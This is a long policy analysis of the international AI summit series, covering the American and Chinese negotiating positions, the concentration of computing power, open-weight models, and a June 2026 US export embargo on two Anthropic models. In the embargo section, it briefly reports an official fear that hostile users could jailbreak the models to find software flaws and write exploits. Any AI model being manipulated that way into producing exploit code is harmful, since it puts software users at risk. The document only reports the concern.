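# National Interests at International AI Summits: Whether China, India, the United States and Other States Can Agree

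## The AI summits and what they can decide

An AI summit is a meeting of governments about artificial intelligence that lasts two days or more. The host also invites technology companies, researchers and civil society groups. The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since then, and Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in June 2027. Every summit so far has ended with a joint text and a list of the countries that support it.

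Being on that list does not legally oblige a government to do anything. The list's length is an easy measure of success, but a poor one for anyone who does not know this.

### Who convenes a summit and who writes its text

An AI summit takes place because a government offers to host it. The series has no founding treaty, no membership rules and no permanent secretariat to prepare meetings and keep records. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) called it an "improvised sequence of summits" in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a University of Oxford policy memo. Two summits later, in July 2026, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) still found informal governance, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat.

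The choice of Geneva shows how summit hosts are selected. In January 2026 the Swiss government confirmed that it intended to hold a summit in 2027, announced that it had the money, and said it expected a final decision at the coming summit in New Delhi, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Three weeks later President Guy Parmelin told the leaders in New Delhi that Switzerland was ready and that the United Arab Emirates would follow in 2028, Swissinfo (2026) reported. The Emirates will also co-chair the Geneva meeting, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). In the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, by contrast, members take turns hosting in an order they settled long ago.

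The host draws up the guest list and chooses the subject. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, while France chose "Action" and India "Impact". For Geneva, the Swiss government picked the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its objectives, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Velasco and colleagues see a trade-off. A host that sets the agenda with little advice from others may get a decisive result, but it may also serve only its own national interests.

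The host's officials normally also write the first draft of the joint text. They send it to the other governments, where each leader's personal representative for the summit, called a sherpa, replies with changes. Most of this happens before the leaders meet. For the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, the member states of the European Union began voting on the text by correspondence on 5 February, extended the vote twice and finished on the evening of the 6th. All of them agreed that the European Commission should endorse the text for the Union, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). On the 7th the Council's staff recirculated the text in the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) because the title had changed slightly. By then, a government that still objected to the substance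 had little time to do more than decline to endorse it.

A host can also publish its own text. At Bletchley Park, the British government published the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) alongside the agreed declaration. The summary is a statement by the United Kingdom as chair, and it does not commit other countries even to its wording.

### The summits so far

To endorse a declaration means to let one's country appear on the list of supporters. The press usually writes "sign".

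| Summit and date | Host | Countries taking part | Joint text | Endorsers | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 and the EU | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | None |
| AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | At least 28 and the EU | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) | Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU | China took part but is on neither list |
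| AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Participants from over 100 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 to 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | India | Over 100 | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | None among the leading AI powers |
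| Geneva AI Summit, 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland, with the United Arab Emirates as co-chair | To come | To come | To come | To come |
| Summit of 2028 | United Arab Emirates | To come | To come | To come | To come |

Published counts of supporting countries differ, mostly because people counted different things or counted on different days. The countries that attended the Bletchley Park summit are the same ones listed as supporters in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Seoul produced two lists because leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second (Yang, 2024, *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*). Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) reproduces the texts from both meetings in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*. In its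 closing announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government mentioned that Chinese officials joined the ministers' discussions, but it did not list China among the signatories.

Counts of the signatories to the Paris summit declaration differ by three countries. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) listed 60 signatories, made up of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The French presidency counted 61 countries, according to AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025). Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives a total of 63, which is the 61 countries plus the same two organisations. Latecomers probably explain the difference, since Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported that the French presidency had said more countries might join in the hours after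 the event.

The New Delhi summit followed the same course. Al Jundi's *86 Nations Call for Safe and Trustworthy AI at India Summit* (2026) gives the count at the close as 86 nations. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published a list of 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poorer countries.

A government's absence from a list in the table does not necessarily mean that it refused to sign. The figure of over 100 countries for Paris covers company staff, academics and campaigners as well as governments, so subtracting the 58 supporters of the Paris text does not give the number of governments that refused. Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand supported the Paris text but are not on the New Delhi list, and the lists alone do not show whether they refused, stayed away or had not yet answered.

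The increase from 28 countries to 58 and then to 90 doesn't necessarily mean that agreement spread, because the hosts were also inviting more people. Six EU member states were on the Bletchley list. All 27 are on the Paris list, where they make up nearly half of the countries, and the EU is also listed separately.

### How a declaration differs from a treaty and from a UN resolution

A treaty binds the states that join it. They usually sign it and then ratify it, often after a vote in parliament, and from then on breaking it violates international law. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a written agreement between states is a treaty if international law governs it, whatever its title. In practice, this depends on whether the states meant to bind themselves.

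The governments at the AI summits did not intend to bind themselves legally. In the texts they "resolve", "recognise", "affirm" and "take note", verbs that diplomats use to avoid creating a duty. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the New Delhi Declaration. The officials in Brussels who handled the Paris text filed it as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. None of the texts provides for ratification, a court or a penalty, and a government can change its mind without having to withdraw from a treaty.

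All 193 member states can vote on a resolution of the UN General Assembly. Each has one vote, and a majority can adopt a text over the objections of the rest, though the Assembly often acts by consensus, as it did in March 2024 with its first resolution on safe AI. Most resolutions only make recommendations to governments, but the Assembly can also create bodies and meetings inside the United Nations. In 2025 it set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of all member states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first session, in July 2026 at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva. The AI summit of June 2027, a separate event, will meet in the same building, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*.

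Governments can't be outvoted at an AI summit, so any country whose signature the host badly wants has something close to a veto over the wording. The host can weaken the text to get more signatures, or keep the wording and publish without the objector, as France did in Paris. An objector loses little by staying out, because its name is simply missing from the list of signatories, whereas in the General Assembly it would have to vote no or abstain in public.

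One subject has been off the table altogether. A note to the Paris text, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces, limits it to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Whatever the governments have agreed, then, they have not agreed it about the use of AI by their own armed forces. (The ministers in Seoul did name the danger that AI could help non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons.)

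Summits can still make modest decisions. Governments can commission joint work, start a project for those who want to join, and choose the next host. They can also give companies an occasion to make promises, as 16 AI developers did in Seoul. Velasco and colleagues argue that the regular dates partly substituted for a formal structure, because companies that made promises in Seoul had to present their plans for managing risk nine months later in Paris. The argument is persuasive for companies that want to be seen at the next summit, but it is harder to apply to governments that are willing to stay away or refuse openly.

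### Three levels of agreement

No summit text is binding, so the following sections assess the summits by how far their agreements affect what governments do. They distinguish three levels of effect.

States agree on wording when they accept the same text. At Bletchley Park, the United States and China both accepted a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models.

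States agree on commitments when they promise the same specific acts. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to work out at what point an AI model's risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

Agreement on conduct means that states change what they do. The governments at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific report on AI risks, and 29 countries then each nominated a representative to the report's advisory panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second full edition, appeared in February 2026.

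The levels are not sharply separated, and hosts have a reason to blur them. The British announcement from Seoul described countries agreeing "to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers' own text sets out a plan to collaborate, with an "ambition" of developing proposals. This is still a commitment, since it includes a task and a date, but a weaker one than the announcement suggests.

A government can also agree at one level and not at another. Italy voted for the EU to endorse the Paris text but, in the same procedure, reserved its position on joining the text's main project, a platform for AI in the public interest, because there were "not enough details" about it. The United States, by contrast, refused the Paris text, yet in May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google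 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as Tanner and colleagues note. The ministers in Seoul had said they would promote outside testing of this kind. Conduct is the best evidence of agreement but the hardest to credit to a meeting, and it is unclear whether the American government would have made these agreements without any summit.

### What the states are bargaining over

Four technical terms come up in almost every dispute between the participants.

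Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The governments at Bletchley Park defined it as models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones of the day, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves, and a frontier model of 2023 is ordinary now. Few companies build such models, and most of them are American or Chinese. A rule about frontier AI therefore places a heavy burden almost entirely on a few states.

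An open-weight model has had its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, published by its developer. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it without the developer's permission. This appeals to countries without a frontier developer of their own, but it also means nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that companies need to train and run AI models, is very unevenly spread across countries. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and the rest of the world has about 10%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI that Tanner and colleagues report.

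Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad. The most important here are American limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These limits do more than any declaration to determine which countries can build frontier AI, but none of the texts from the four summits mentions them.

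## What the United States and China want from a summit

Every summit host has reason to want both the United States and China to join, since together they hold most of the computing power for advanced AI. Both governments have said what they want in plans, speeches and statements to the United Nations. The American position on international cooperation changed sharply in 2025. China's demands have stayed much the same since 2023, but it now has more to offer the countries whose support it wants.

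### American policy before and after January 2025

Under President Joe Biden, the United States both helped write and endorsed international texts on AI. It supported the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and in 2024 it led the UN General Assembly's resolution on safe AI and backed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. It also founded an AI safety institute, which reached testing agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, as Tanner and colleagues note.

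Like Biden's administration, Donald Trump's first administration worked with other countries on AI. It endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and helped to found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The refusals since 2025 are a policy of Trump's second term, and a later president could reverse it.

Soon after returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. In February his government declined to endorse the Paris text, and Vice President J.D. Vance warned the summit against heavy regulation. But CSIS points out that officials had not rejected global governance of AI outright.

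The White House set out the new policy in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, which begins by stating that America is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In the last of the plan's three parts, on diplomacy, the White House wrote that the United States must spread American AI systems, hardware and standards throughout the world and turn its lead into "an enduring global alliance". One heading there is "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The White House supported joint work by like-minded nations, but complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and "vague 'codes of conduct'", or had come under the influence of Chinese companies (quoted in Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026).

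Under the plan, American officials were still to argue their case inside the international bodies. Two weeks later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told ministers from the Pacific region that America meant to be "the global partner of choice" (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*).

In September, Kratsios told a UN debate that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert central control over AI, Axios (2025) reported. The U.S. government also told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive". CSIS interprets the September speech as a decision to shrink the role of international bodies, whereas the July plan had proposed competing for influence within them.

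### The New Delhi speech and the export programme

The administration's fullest statement of what it wants from other governments is *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), a speech he gave in New Delhi in February 2026. Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI", and most press reports led with that sentence or one like it, but he spent more of the speech on a sales pitch.

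Kratsios argued that AI policy must be local because it has to serve particular people. Joining an international scheme, he said, is either an empty gesture or a loss of self-determination. He also rejected building everything at home, because the "AI stack" (chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications) is too complex for any one country. He concluded that a government should buy the best components now and let its own companies develop alongside them. He called this "real AI sovereignty", which he defined as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people".

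The American AI Exports Program, run by the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, is meant to supply that technology. It began with a July 2025 executive order on exporting the American AI stack, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarised. Under the Action Plan, groups of American companies propose complete packages, the Commerce Department selects among them, and other agencies then help close deals that meet American security requirements.

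Kratsios said developing countries lack money and technical skill, and the administration announced programmes to address both. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the Treasury was starting a World Bank fund to help countries adopt AI, and other agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, had new financing programmes. A Tech Prosperity Corps within the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service, would send people with technical skills to help buyers use AI in public services. Under a National Champions Initiative, the Commerce Department would include a partner country's leading AI companies in the package that country buys.

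None of this requires a summit declaration. Kratsios said he hoped that sovereignty of this kind would become "an occasion for bilateral diplomacy", meaning deals between the United States and one other government at a time. A summit is therefore useful to the administration mainly because it can meet buyers there.

### The American position in autumn 2026

Since the New Delhi summit, the US administration has gone further and asked other governments not to create international AI bodies either. The United States chairs the G20 in 2026. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, Stan (2026) reports that a White House official said, before a meeting in North Carolina on 1 September, that Washington would press members not to set up new institutions for governing AI. Stan adds that the administration was not proposing rules of its own, and that Canada had signalled it would argue for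 more attention to public trust and safety.

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said the United States would watch the technology through its Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026) reports that he also compared people who warn about AI with people who warn about global warming. Less than an hour before Trump spoke, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for "responsible pacing" of AI and more safeguards.

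Few others supported the administration's position in the speech. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, called the White House and its allies "lonely" and noted that even Xi Jinping, China's leader, took a different position. Some of the companies whose growth Trump said he was protecting also disagreed with him. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight.

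The refusal has never been quite complete. In June Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said the government was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio). According to Nextgov, he added that the administration had not yet decided how to do this. In July the administration sent a White House adviser to the UN's Global Dialogue, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth.

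### What the administration will and will not endorse

The US administration wants a summit text to describe AI as an opportunity, encourage countries to adopt it, and leave regulation to each government. It produced an example in June 2026, when the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on "AI Opportunity" at a meeting of Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. Helberg said there that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

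The United States will not accept binding rules or a new international body with authority over AI. It also objects to certain subjects, such as climate and equity, which Kratsios described in New Delhi as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for bureaucracy. A year earlier, the administration had turned down the Paris text, which had "Inclusive" and "Sustainable" in its title.

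The New Delhi Declaration stayed within these limits, and the United States endorsed it. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) cites the words "voluntary" and "non-binding" in the text and suggests that the administration may be open to cooperation of that kind. This fits American policy at home. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release, but expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Since the United States refuses to license its own developers, it is unlikely to let an international body do so.

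Commercial interest explains a good part of the American position. Kratsios said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American platforms live abroad. Foreign rules would raise the cost of serving those customers. But commerce does not explain the whole position. Microsoft and Meta took part in the UN launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025, which their own government skipped, and by 2026 two leading developers wanted more oversight than the White House did. Rivalry with China and a dislike of international organisations that extends well beyond AI better explain the rest. CSIS also says that the administration doubts the largest risks are real, which removes the main reason for common rules.

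### Whether the American offer creates dependence

A country whose hospitals and ministries depend on American chips and models gives the United States a means of pressure. The White House lends some support to this worry in the Action Plan, where it presents exports as a way to bind other countries into an American alliance. Many delegates in New Delhi had the same fear, according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026). Trump had recently threatened to take Greenland by force, and governments in Europe, Canada and India were reconsidering how far they could rely on American technology.

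Four months later, the fear had a concrete example. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the United States abruptly placed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's models, causing "massive disruptions" for foreign companies and governments using them. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution argued in the title of an essay that the embargo "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

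Kratsios had answered the general charge in advance. He said American companies would build data centres inside the buyer's borders ("They build it; it's yours"), sensitive data would stay there, and local developers could adapt American open-source models to their own languages. He denied that the United States was seeking to lock customers in. He also had a fair point about the alternative, since a joint report by Brookings and a European research centre concluded that most countries cannot build every layer of the stack themselves. The report recommended "managed interdependence", in which a country works out what it depends on and spreads the risk among several suppliers.

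Kratsios's answer is convincing for buildings, data and any model whose parameters the buyer holds. It is much weaker for replacement chips and for closed frontier models, which customers use over the internet and can suddenly lose access to. The countries that lost access to Anthropic's models in June had bought the kind of technology he called best in class.

### What China has asked for since 2023

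Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit and one day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China. The initiative is a short list of principles, four of which recur in nearly everything Chinese officials have said since about AI governance.

China wants every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or political system. In practice this is an argument against export controls, because a country that cannot buy advanced chips cannot exercise the right fully. China also objects to exclusive groups and "ideological lines" that keep some countries out. It wants developing countries to get more help and a larger say in making the rules. It also wants the work done within the United Nations, where developing countries hold most of the votes.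 In 2023 it supported talks there on a new international institution for AI.

China turned these principles into a programme in its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, three days after the American plan. According to CSIS, the Action Plan treats the UN as the main forum for AI governance and ties rule-making to narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, by Yao (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai, describes two other initiatives China issued that year. One, on applying AI across the economy, promotes the technology as an "international public good", as the Action Plan does. The other is on building open-source AI through international cooperation. At the Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu attacked "artificially imposed technological barriers" and called for standards that countries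 agree by consensus.

Xi repeated the main demands in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and that governments should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He also offered 5,000 training places over five years to people from developing countries. In September, while Trump was rejecting international control, China was still "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

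China no longer relies only on the UN. In July 2026 it and 28 other countries founded a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. China's approach to safety has also changed, though observers at the Shanghai conference disagreed about how much. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo calls Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and describes a growing network of Chinese laboratories and institutes that test advanced models. In the same collection, Alvin Wang Graylin reports hearing from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" still mostly means control of information. The 2023 initiative already asked developers to keep AI under human control, so Xi's remarks are less new than Triolo suggests. The testing institutes are better evidence of change, though Triolo found little sign that the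 strongest of them can require companies to hand over a model before release.

### How open-weight models serve China's policy

China's demand for equal access is more persuasive because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, which foreign governments and start-ups can run without paying for each use. Chinese officials can point to these models as proof that China shares AI while the United States restricts it.

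During a week of UN meetings on AI in Geneva in July 2026, Chinese officials and executives spoke to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere about what open-source AI could do for their economies. The heads of the leading American laboratories were absent. Capelouto calls the Chinese approach "token diplomacy", after the units of text that language models process, and compares it with the ports and railways that China built abroad in the previous decade.

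Malaysia is an example of how such a country can use the models. Yao reports that a Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, runs AI services on Chinese chips with DeepSeek's open models, and that a national platform has adapted models from another Chinese developer, Z.ai, to keep data under Malaysian control. The system is national in that Malaysians operate it and hold the data, but its chips and original models are Chinese.

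China's policy of openness on AI models probably began as a business decision. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers earn little from text models at home and increasingly depend on foreign customers. The heads of the laboratories said that they faced no government pressure to close their models. Openness also suits a country short of advanced chips, because foreign users who run a model themselves supply their own computing power.

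The policy may not last, for the same reason. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that the Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models. Graylin suggests three possible reasons why these reports differ from what the laboratories told him: the companies do not yet know, officials disagree among themselves, or the limits would be narrower than a ban on open weights. Governments could keep any models they had already downloaded but would have no right to later ones.

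Officials from several governments told Capelouto that they were wary of Chinese models because the makers do not disclose the training data and the models' answers on sensitive subjects lean towards Beijing's views. China built and financed Tanzania's national fibre network, but Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads the country's ICT commission, said that "America leads the pack" and plans to let local start-ups use models from either country. Other customers, including Singapore and the Saudi oil company Aramco, have adopted Chinese models, and the China analyst Samm Sacks argues that users abroad can alter an open model to remove its restrictions.

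### What China will and will not endorse

China wants summit texts to recognise the central role of the UN, every country's right to develop AI, and the need to build up skills and infrastructure in poorer countries. It also welcomes praise for open-source AI. China endorsed the texts of Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, although Perrigo observed that it was "all but absent" from the New Delhi summit. The meeting fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, and India is a strategic rival.

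China objects to rules made by a small group of rich countries and to wording that would justify keeping technology from it. Ma warned the Security Council that AI governance must not become a game for a "club of wealthy nations". China also has a domestic reason to insist on each state's authority over AI within its borders, because its own rules require companies to keep politically sensitive material out of their models' output. A summit text on safety is acceptable to China so long as each government can decide what safety means at home.

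The commercial interest is clearest in the requests that Chinese contacts described to Graylin in Shanghai. Most often, they wanted Washington to take Chinese companies off its lists of sanctioned and restricted firms. They also asked for access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Only the United States, not a summit, can grant these requests. A sentence against "technological barriers" in a summit declaration would still help China, which could quote it each time the United States added a restriction.

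### Whether China's multilateralism is a way round American controls

In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, the American critics Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) describe China's diplomats as being on an "offensive". CSIS says China can use the UN to blunt the American lead and gain goodwill, because standards made by consensus would dilute American influence. A State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that the department expects Chinese help to end in "dependency on Chinese infrastructure". Others accuse the American export programme of creating dependency too.

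The timing of the 2023 initiative and the requests that Graylin collected both support the critics. China's conduct has also been less open than its principles. It objects to exclusive groups, yet WAICO's founders include no major Western democracy. Limits on exporting Chinese models would also be the kind of measure it condemns in others.

Three replies deserve weight. CSIS itself finds that China has taken much the same position at Bletchley Park, in Paris and at the UN, which makes it more predictable than the American one. Yao argues that export controls and rival technology alliances also raise costs for smaller countries, so they have reason to complain too. Governments also want help. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, they ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues.

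Graylin concludes that the critics are right about China's motives but wrong about the consequences, because a poor country that gets training and a usable model benefits whether or not China also wanted to weaken American controls. This argument is persuasive for training places and model weights, but less so for technical standards, which can tie a country to one supplier for decades. Capelouto notes that Chinese companies have already helped shape UN standards for facial recognition, and that many developing countries adopted them.

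### Where the two positions are compatible on paper

The two governments still endorsed the same text in New Delhi, and a drafter can use each government's documents to find wording that suits both.

Access to AI for developing countries is the easiest subject for the two governments to agree on. Kratsios said that these countries are "falling behind developed economies at a fundamental inflection point", and Chinese officials have made the same complaint for years. Each government offers money or training and hopes that the recipients will then use its technology. A declaration can call for wider access without mentioning whose chips or models the countries should use.

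Kratsios and the Chinese government also mean different things by "sovereignty." Kratsios uses it to mean buying good technology and running it at home, while the Chinese government uses it to mean freedom from outside interference, including attempts to block a country's purchases. A text that affirms each country's right to choose its own path satisfies both, as long as it does not define the word.

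Both governments also favour open models. "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" is a heading in the American Action Plan, and Xi called in Shanghai for countries to "encourage open source". The New Delhi Declaration's description of "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as a foundation for public trust is as easy for both to accept, because it does not specify who would test a system or against what standard.

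The United States and China disagree about institutions. China wants the UN to be the main forum, and the United States wants no new body, so a text acceptable to both can only "take note" of the UN's work or leave it out. They disagree even more clearly about export controls, since China would like a text to condemn them and the United States would not sign one that did.

American and Chinese interests overlap most on stopping criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. Graylin thought Chinese officials would respond poorly to proposals about machines escaping human control, but might accept joint work against people who use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. Helberg listed cyberattacks first among the harms he thought worth coordinating on, though the talks he described were with American allies.

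## What India, Europe and the other states want

Most of the roughly 100 governments that attend an AI summit do not build the technology under discussion. Their hospitals, ministries and companies use chips and models from the United States or China, so their negotiators bargain as customers with few other suppliers. They want affordable access that nobody can cut off, but they disagree about whether common rules would help them get it.

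### How concentrated the technology is

In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of research on who controls chips and models, customs records yield an estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. About 10% has gone to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. (The UN panel's slightly different figures cover only the 500 largest AI supercomputers.)

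Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5%. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's computing power, so the true share is perhaps 7 or 8%. Since the five American companies also run data centres abroad, a machine in Germany or India may belong to a company that has to obey American export law.

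Model development is similarly concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with five. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. The counts are rough, because researchers pick the models by hand and assign them to countries by where their authors work, but the gap between the top two and the rest is too wide for that to matter.

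Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Perrigo in New Delhi that because frontier AI comes from so few places, "you don't really need much of the rest of the world to weigh in". This is slightly overstated, since the United States relies on TSMC in Taiwan for almost all its leading AI chips and on other countries for minerals and parts. But few of the governments at a summit control anything that either AI power depends on.

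### The American embargo of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general release three days earlier, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI. Mythos 5 was a version of the same technology with fewer safeguards, for selected users. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

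The administration feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models (bypass their safeguards) and use them to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit those flaws. Anthropic said the concern did not justify the order.

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days later. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had already said that the restrictions showed the danger of relying on a few American providers, Fortune (2026) reported. French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but he called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Newsday (2026). The leaders discussed a plan to let "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models, which would help those partners strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access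 to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted "certain trusted partners". But *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the organisations that regained Mythos that week were more than 100 companies and federal agencies based in the United States. The allies who had discussed the trusted-partner idea in Evian had to wait until 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls altogether. Anthropic announced at the same time that it would let federal authorities test future models before release.

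The embargo lasted only 18 days and also affected American customers. Fable had been on sale for just three days, so few foreign services could have depended on it, despite reports of "massive disruptions". Buyers were worried about the precedent. The order treated Canada and France the same as Russia, and an American company and the American government settled the terms on which access resumed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

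Governments drew opposite lessons from it. Austria asked the European Commission to consider hosting Anthropic inside the EU, according to The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026). Hosting the company would still leave Europe dependent on an American firm, and Washington seems unlikely to let its best models leave the country. Yet in the last week of June, while the controls were still partly in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on supply chains. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concludes that allies will have to get used to being trusted partners "only in some cases".

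### AI sovereignty and managed interdependence

Governments describe what they lacked in June as sovereignty. Stanford HAI defines AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to make independent decisions about developing, using and governing AI systems within its jurisdiction. It has several layers, including computing infrastructure, data, models, applications and skilled people, and a country can be strong in one and weak in another.

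Many governments begin with infrastructure. Europe and Central Asia had three state-backed AI supercomputers in 2018 and 44 in 2025. By then Latin America had eight, the Middle East and North Africa three, and South Asia two. Private companies build much of what governments call national infrastructure. OpenAI has Stargate partnerships for data centres with the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, India and others, and the chip company Nvidia works with local telecoms firms on what it calls AI factories. Like the American export packages, such centres leave governments dependent on others for new chips and closed models.

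Under "managed interdependence", which Brookings proposed with the Centre for European Policy Studies, a government would do four things:

- map where it depends on others, layer by layer;
- choose the few gaps it can realistically close;
- spread its purchases among several suppliers and partners;
- use technical standards and its own buying rules to make sure that systems from different suppliers work together.

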